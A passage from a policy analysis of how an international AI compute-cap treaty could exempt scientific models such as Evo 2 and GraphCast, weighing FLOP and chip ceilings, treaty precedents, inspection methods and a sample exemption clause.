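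Science would slow down somewhat even under a generous whitelist, because many of its methods come from language modelling. These include the techniques that Ku and colleagues used to extend Evo 2's design to sequences of a million letters. A treaty that stopped research on language models would end that source of new methods, even if the whitelist would have allowed scientific models to use them.

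### Is the line clear, or is it blurring?

Most of the models discussed so far are easy to distinguish from general-purpose ones. GraphCast, for example, wasn't trained on text and can't write code. It can only output weather maps. Training it with a thousand times as much compute might improve those maps, but it wouldn't let the model produce anything else. GenCast, Aurora, ORBIT and AERIS, the AlphaFold models, and UMA, GNoME and MatterGen are similarly limited to the kinds of output they were designed to produce.

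Evo 2, EDEN, ESM3 and ESMC are slightly harder to distinguish from general-purpose models because they learn from sequences in much the way language models do. Ku and colleagues found that models of Evo 2's design could recall details from anywhere in a million letters of context, a skill language models also need. But recalling a stretch of DNA is very different from following an instruction, and a developer who wanted a language model would gain little by starting from one of these.

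Specialised models also remain useful to developers of general ones. Intern-S2-Preview's developers used AlphaFold 3 and another specialised model, RFdiffusion, to judge how well their model designed proteins that bind to a target.

The argument that the line between scientific and general-purpose models is blurring concerns the language models in the table, ether0 and the assistants built on frontier models. The best evidence is a comparison in *Intern-S1-Pro*. The developers trained their model on the same biological information as a specialised model, but rewritten in more fluent prose. Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of 21 tasks, with an average score of 52 against 39. The developers conclude that a large enough general model can beat a specialised one in the specialised model's own field.

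That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. The specialised model was also a language model, but a far smaller one, so the result may reflect size more than generality. The comparison didn't include Evo 2 or ESM3, and the specialised model won on one task, sorting RNA into families, by 63 to 35. Still, if later work confirms the finding against the best sequence models, an exemption based on the narrow definition above would protect the weaker tools and deny scientists the stronger ones.

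The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its three models within about a year, and each emphasized acting as an agent more than the last. A definition that excludes them would cover nearly all the large scientific runs of 2025 and early 2026, but it might cover a shrinking share of the models scientists ask to train. Requests to train models outside the definition would be hard to refuse, because the scientific benefits would be real, but granting them would allow the training of general-purpose agents, which the cap is meant to prevent.

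## What limits and checks could an exemption carry?

A cap on the FLOP used in a training run limits the model a laboratory can produce, but does little to limit what its engineers learn. A cap on the number of chips a project may use at once limits this learning most directly, because engineers learn the hardest frontier skills by keeping a very large cluster running. Earlier treaties offer some evidence that exemptions shrink when their users have to reapply every year. Inspectors could check most of these limits on a scientific run, but not how much its staff had learned.

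Drafters have at least seven options, which they can combine.

| Option | Effect on the model | Effect on the team's practice | Main cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP ceiling per run | Limits it directly | Little | Rules out the largest models |
| Yearly FLOP total per country | Little, unless the total is very low | Limits the number of teams | Laboratories compete for a share |
| Ceiling on chips used at once | Makes very large runs too slow | Limits it most directly | Runs take longer |
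| Approval run by run | Officials can refuse or shrink it | Officials can refuse runs that look like practice | Delay and paperwork |
| Expiry date | None | Ends it unless governments renew | Long projects become risky |
| Publication of methods | None | None, and may spread useful methods | Companies lose trade secrets |
| Reporting on staff | None | Makes it visible | Less privacy for researchers |

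### Limit the FLOP or the chips?

Suppose a treaty with a general cap of 10^24 FLOP let scientific models go up to 10^25. A laboratory could then train a genome model with more than four times Evo 2's compute. The higher ceiling would also limit the damage if officials mistook a general-purpose model for a scientific one, because the model would have at most about a quarter of Llama 3.1's training compute. The compute counted toward the ceiling should include the training of any earlier model whose weights the run starts from.

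But a laboratory could complete the whole run on 100,000 chips in three days, then do another the next week. Every model would stay within the ceiling, and the engineers would get regular practice on a frontier-sized cluster.

A chip ceiling would prevent that. The table assumes 40% utilisation and the same failure rate as before, one per 50,000 chip-hours.

| H100s allowed at once | Average time between failures | Repeating Evo 2 | A run of 10^25 FLOP | Repeating Grok 4 |
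|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4 days | 128 days | 19 months | 78 years |
| 2,048 | 1 day | 32 days | 143 days | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 7 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 16 hours | 3 days | 5 months |

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about seven million chip-hours, so it would have around 140 failures on a cluster of any size. The ceiling on the number of chips determines how often they happen. With 2,048 chips, failures would be infrequent enough for engineers to restart the job by hand, so they would have little need to practise automatic recovery.

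Under that ceiling, a genome training run of 10^25 FLOP would take nearly five months, which is tolerable in a field where Evo 2's training already took "several months". However, DeepSeek trained V3 on the same number of chips, so a team could still practise at the scale needed for a strong language model of late 2024. Lowering the ceiling to 512 chips would make that practice much slower, but the genome run would then take 19 months, so no chip ceiling allows the largest genome models while ruling out modest language models.

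The MIRI draft's power to restrict bandwidth between chips could enforce such a ceiling. For an exempt project, the technical body could allow fast connections within a group of 2,048 chips and only slow ones between groups. Inspectors can examine cables and network equipment without judging anyone's intentions.

### One tonne a year

A country with ten projects of this size would have ten practised teams and more than 20,000 chips, so drafters might also want a national limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one for its most dangerous chemicals, known as Schedule 1, which include nerve agents. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a country use them for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical weapons. The country may hold at most one tonne in total at any time and acquire at most one tonne a year. Even within those limits,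 it must be able to justify the types and quantities by their purpose.

Most production must take place at a single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500 litres, and the equipment can't be set up for continuous operation. These rules limit how fast a country could produce a weapon if it broke its promise, much as a chip ceiling would limit how fast a laboratory could train a forbidden model.

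Smaller producers face lighter rules. Other approved facilities can make up to 10 kilograms a year, and laboratories making less than 100 grams don't have to declare anything or accept routine inspections. This lightest tier doesn't cover laboratories working on protection, the permitted purpose closest to military use. A country must give 180 days' notice before it opens a single small-scale facility. Each year it declares what the facility made and what it expects to make the next year, and inspectors check these figures on site.

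The one-tonne limit is small compared with the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia declared when it joined the convention. No declared facility is publicly known to have exceeded the limit, and the best-known violations have involved undeclared weapons. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined and declared its stocks. The limit seems to have worked for the facilities it covers, but it offers little reassurance about others.

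An AI treaty could copy the national total by capping the compute each country uses for exempt training. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, a country could train three models at 10^25 FLOP each, or 13 that each use as much compute as Evo 2. Thirteen projects could still employ most of the roughly 150 people thought to matter most to frontier training, so drafters who wanted to disperse them would need a lower cap. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow only four runs on the scale of Evo 2. Laboratories would then compete for a share, and a government might favour its national champion over a university.

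The single facility is a less attractive precedent. It makes chemical production easier to inspect, but an AI equivalent would put a country's best training engineers in one building with its best scientific cluster, which is what a government planning a breakout would want. Drafters could instead keep projects at separate monitored sites and limit the equipment at each.

### Asking again every year

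Exempt users could be required to justify their exemption repeatedly, as they are under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The protocol required rich countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to fumigate soil, from 2005, and developing countries to do so from 2015. A government could apply for a "critical use" exemption where farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. An expert committee reviews each application and can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, and then the protocol's member countries decide.

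Requests to use methyl bromide fell from 18,700 tonnes for 2005, in more than 140 applications, to 2.85 tonnes for 2025, in one application, according to *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) by TEAP, the protocol's technical and economic panel. The last applicant was Canada, on behalf of a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), from the trade site Farms.com, reports that Canada's pesticide regulator has since cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting.

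Between 2008 and 2012, the countries approved 12% to 20% less than applicants requested each year. Most of the decline in approved amounts came from applicants asking for less as alternatives spread. Annual review probably encouraged them to look for alternatives, since each application had to explain why none would work. The countries had also agreed that later requests should not increase except in unforeseen circumstances.

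The protocol has a separate exemption for fumigating goods for quarantine or before shipment, which doesn't need critical-use approval. TEAP (2025) reports that this use rose by about 25% in 2024, to around 10,000 tonnes, even though alternatives exist for most pre-shipment use. Both exemptions cover the same gas, but only use under the one that requires annual applications has nearly disappeared. The comparison isn't perfect, because importing countries often demand quarantine treatment, while a strawberry grower can choose another way to treat the soil.

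Farmers may also have cut their use of the gas by less than the reported decline suggests. Some may have used stocks from before the ban, and only countries that apply for a critical-use exemption have to report what they hold. TEAP thinks unreported stocks may be around 1,000 tonnes, some 350 times Canada's last request. The Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol repeated in 2024 that applicants are asked to report stocks, but this doesn't cover countries that don't apply. An AI treaty should require everyone who owns a large cluster to report it, including owners who don't want an exemption.

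Run-by-run approval would suit scientific training in one respect, because officials could ask a laboratory why a smaller model wouldn't be enough and use scaling experiments as some evidence to judge the answer. But methyl bromide was being phased out, whereas genome researchers hope to train larger models as they collect more data, so a rule against any increase would eventually prevent useful work. Yearly applications would also be awkward for a team that needs three years to gather data and might then be refused. Officials could offer provisional approval at the start and check the final code and data later.

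### What happens if nobody renews the clause?

Drafters can also give the whole exemption an expiry date. This matters more than usual under the MIRI draft because the United States and China each have a veto. Either country could block the removal of a permanent exemption, even after the other had become convinced that it was dangerous. An exemption that expired after five years would continue only if neither country blocked its renewal. This favours caution, but a political dispute could end useful science.

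Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that a time limit on a whole AI agreement would be easy to verify and has good precedents. He warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse may spend its last months preparing to expand, and that companies would know exactly when to lobby governments. If an exemption had a time limit, laboratories would rush to finish large runs before their permission ended. A yearly national total would limit that rush, and officials could let runs approved before the deadline finish.

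### When the peaceful use looks like the banned one

Some permitted activities are almost impossible to separate from forbidden ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, for example to release natural gas or create underground storage. Designers can also learn about weapons from these explosions. When the two countries agreed in 1974 to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, they left peaceful explosions for a separate agreement, which they signed in 1976.

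In their 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, the United States and the Soviet Union limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit they had set for weapons tests. Engineers could set off a group of charges with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, enough for a large excavation, if the other country could identify each explosion and confirm that none exceeded 150 kilotons. If the combined yield exceeded 150 kilotons, the country conducting the explosions had to admit observers from the other. The treaty thus allowed a larger total yield for peaceful purposes but no larger single explosion.

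The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after both countries had stopped peaceful explosions, the United States in 1973 and the Soviet Union in 1988. Nobody ever had to use its rules for observing large group explosions. The treaty is therefore better evidence of what checks two rivals could agree to than of how well those checks work.

A language model trained on science may be as useful for general work as any other, so a treaty should give it the same cap as other language models, however good its purpose. A higher cap makes sense only for models that inspectors can distinguish by their data, outputs and starting weights. Drafters could still let hospitals or chemists do more training runs, each within the ordinary cap, just as the 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty allowed more explosions but not bigger ones.

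### Should exempt projects publish their methods?

Openness would let outside scientists check whether a project was doing real research and benefit from its work. It would also be a change for much of the field. Epoch AI found that about 58% of the 1,196 biology models in its database came with code for running the model, but only 28% came with training code. About 46% came with training data and 23% with weights.

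The case for secrecy is also strongest for training code, because methods for genome models may work for language models too. The MIRI draft forbids publishing banned research, so a duty to publish everything could force a laboratory to breach another article. A better rule would require developers to publish their scientific results and a general description of the model, and to show the full training code only to inspectors. Companies would also keep more of their trade secrets, but other scientists would find it harder to reproduce the work.

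### Reporting on the people

Reports on staff wouldn't reduce the practice a team gets, but they would show other governments who was getting it. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring of researchers' employment, while seven include on-site inspectors. One of the two, the MIRI draft, would let a government supervise foreign officials' interviews with its researchers.

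An exempt project could report the name, role, and joining and leaving dates of any staff member who had helped train a model above, say, 10^25 FLOP. If many such people suddenly joined a minor weather project, it would be worth asking why. Limiting how many a project could employ would do more to restrict their practice in training models, but it would also turn some of them away. Governments might prefer to keep them in known jobs, as the programme for Soviet weapons scientists tried to do.

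A list of people who have worked on frontier models would become less useful over time, because after ten years many of the best engineers might have learned their skills entirely on exempt projects. The reports should therefore cover anyone who plans or runs a large exempt training job, whatever they did before. This would be a real intrusion for young biologists who have never worked on a language model, and some would choose smaller projects to avoid it.

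### What could inspectors establish?

Before a run, inspectors could read the training code and check where the weights came from. The code should also show what outputs the developer is training the model to produce and how many chips the job will use. Nobody can read trillions of letters of DNA, but inspectors can measure the share of ordinary text by examining a random sample. If the true share were 5%, the margin of error with 1,000 passages would be about:

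2 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

A sample of 10,000 passages would reduce that to less than half a point. Genomes are easy to check because English looks nothing like a string of A, C, G and T. Judging whether a table of chemical measurements came from real experiments would take more expertise. In either case, the inspection shows what the laboratory plans to do, so inspectors need other checks once training starts.

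Inspectors could use checkpoints to confirm that a genome model was getting better at predicting DNA but still couldn't answer a question or write a program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing the performance of checkpoints with scaling laws, the curves that developers fit to the results of scaling experiments. If a model improved much faster or slower than its declared data and compute predicted, the developer would need to explain why. New scientific designs may not have well-measured curves, however, so an odd result would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

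Rerunning part of a model's training can establish that the declared code and data produced the declared model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an operator reporting enough about a job for a data centre trusted by both sides to repeat part of it. Inspectors would start from one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed, and see whether they reached the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips don't always add numbers in the same order.

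Suppose a laboratory divided a run of 10^25 FLOP into 1,000 equal stretches and inspectors repeated 30 of them at random. That would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 days on 512 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the declaration were wrong for a tenth of the stretches, the chance of choosing at least one of those would be:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the security of the trusted data centre could be a serious problem, because some governments may consider the details of their computing as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Scientific runs should be among the easier ones to check, because a laboratory training on public genomes would have little to hide, though a company with a private collection would have more.

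Inspectors can't detect undeclared work by rerunning what a laboratory declared. To account for all of a cluster's time, they also need to measure its power use and network traffic or watch it in person. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared facilities to work well, partly because officials could cut the power if other checks left them in doubt. They assess only technical feasibility, however, and a government might strongly resist letting foreign officials switch off its weather centre.

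Auditors stationed inside a laboratory could see things that can't be learned from code and checkpoints, such as who attended planning meetings, how engineers dealt with failures and whether the scientists used the finished model. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. An auditor could recognise a project that existed mainly to train engineers, but couldn't measure how ready those engineers were to build a frontier model. Companies would also worry about what a foreign auditor might learn, so this check is probably best kept for the few largest projects.

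### Extra conditions for biology

All three known scientific models above 10^24 FLOP were trained on biological sequences, so biologists would be the main users of an exemption. Someone might also use their models to help make a biological weapon, which is why the US set a low reporting threshold for such models in 2023.

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the 1,196 models, or about 38. More than half of those 38 were frontier language models. Safeguards were documented for 95% of all the frontier language models, but for only 1.4% of the other models. Only 3% of the 1,196 had a documented risk assessment or a test for risky abilities before release. Many of the models are small and may pose little danger, so they may not have needed safeguards. Even so, the figures show that a treaty couldn't rely on the field's usual practice.

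RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the risks of 57 leading tools for the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They placed 13 tools, about 23%, in the category that most needed action. Eight of the 13 were fully open for anyone to download. The index concentrated on the most capable tools, so the 23% figure can't be applied to all biology models.

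About a third of the biology models that have safeguards rely on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 do this for certain viruses. Epoch AI doesn't judge how well such measures work, but cautions that some are easy to remove from a model whose weights are public. A condition that applied only before training would therefore be too weak. Officials would also need to decide who could have the weights once the model was finished.

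Checks on training can conflict with keeping a model's weights secure. The MIRI draft lets its technical body ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and share information about a training run with the United States and China. If a biology model has dangerous abilities, every extra copy adds a risk. Inspectors could instead test such a model at the laboratory and leave the weights there.

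An exemption can't cover every biosecurity risk, because it applies only to unusually large training runs. Epoch AI thinks compute may matter even less for misuse than for biological ability in general. A small specialised model could be riskier than a large one, and anyone could train it with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the treaty's technical body. Governments would need separate national rules for such models.

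### A sample clause

The clause below is written to fit the MIRI draft, which caps training at 10^24 FLOP. It uses the previous section's definition of a scientific model, and its numbers are proposals for discussion.

1. A model qualifies as scientific if its weights start as random numbers or come from another qualifying model, at least 95% of all its training data are non-text scientific data, and its developer does not train it to produce free text, computer code or commands.
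2. The technical body may authorise the training of a qualifying model above the general cap and the cap on post-training. The model's total training, including that of any model it starts from, shall not exceed 10^25 FLOP. Qualifying runs below the general cap shall have a presumption of approval.
3. An authorised run shall use no more than 2,048 H100-equivalents at once. The runs authorised in one country shall not exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a calendar year.
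4. Each authorisation covers one run and lapses after 12 months unless renewed. The developer shall explain why a smaller run would not serve the scientific purpose.
5. The developer shall give inspectors access to its code, data and checkpoints, keep the records needed to rerun parts of the training, and report the staff who plan and run it. It shall publish the scientific results.
6. A model trained on biological sequences also requires an independent biosecurity assessment before training and another before anyone outside the project receives its weights.
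7. This clause expires after five years unless the Executive Council renews it.

The clause would hardly affect GraphCast. Its developers could repeat the training run, an estimated 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, without permission or monitoring. If the true total were slightly above 10^22 FLOP, the model would qualify easily and have a presumption of approval. A version trained with 100 times as much compute would also qualify easily, with the same presumption, and would still be below the general cap.

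A successor to Evo 2 trained with 10^25 FLOP would reach the clause's limit for one model and use a third of its country's yearly total. If its developers scaled parameters and data in proportion, it would have about 85 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion letters of DNA. That is twice as much DNA as any of the largest genome projects has used, so the laboratory would have to explain where the extra data would come from or why repeating the old data was worthwhile. If the successor started from Evo 2's weights, it would have 7.75 × 10^24 FLOP left for new training.

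On 2,048 H100s, the full run would take 143 days at 40% utilisation and about 168 at the 34% achieved in Evo 2's speed tests. At 14%, it would take more than 13 months, and the laboratory would have to renew its permission before the run finished. The laboratory would also need to plan a run a few per cent below the ceiling, so that it could repeat work after failures. Biosecurity experts would assess the project before training began, and the developers might not be allowed to release the weights as openly as the Arc Institute released Evo 2's.

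A language model further trained on protein data would not qualify under the first paragraph, because its weights come from a language model, so the ordinary limits on post-training would apply. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the largest Gemma 2, a laboratory could train on about 62 billion amino acids without permission and up to about 620 billion with approval. Training on Profluent's collection of 1.1 trillion amino acids would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit. The laboratory could instead use the whole collection to train a protein model of the same size from scratch. That run would have a presumption of approval, but biologists could not question the finished model in English.
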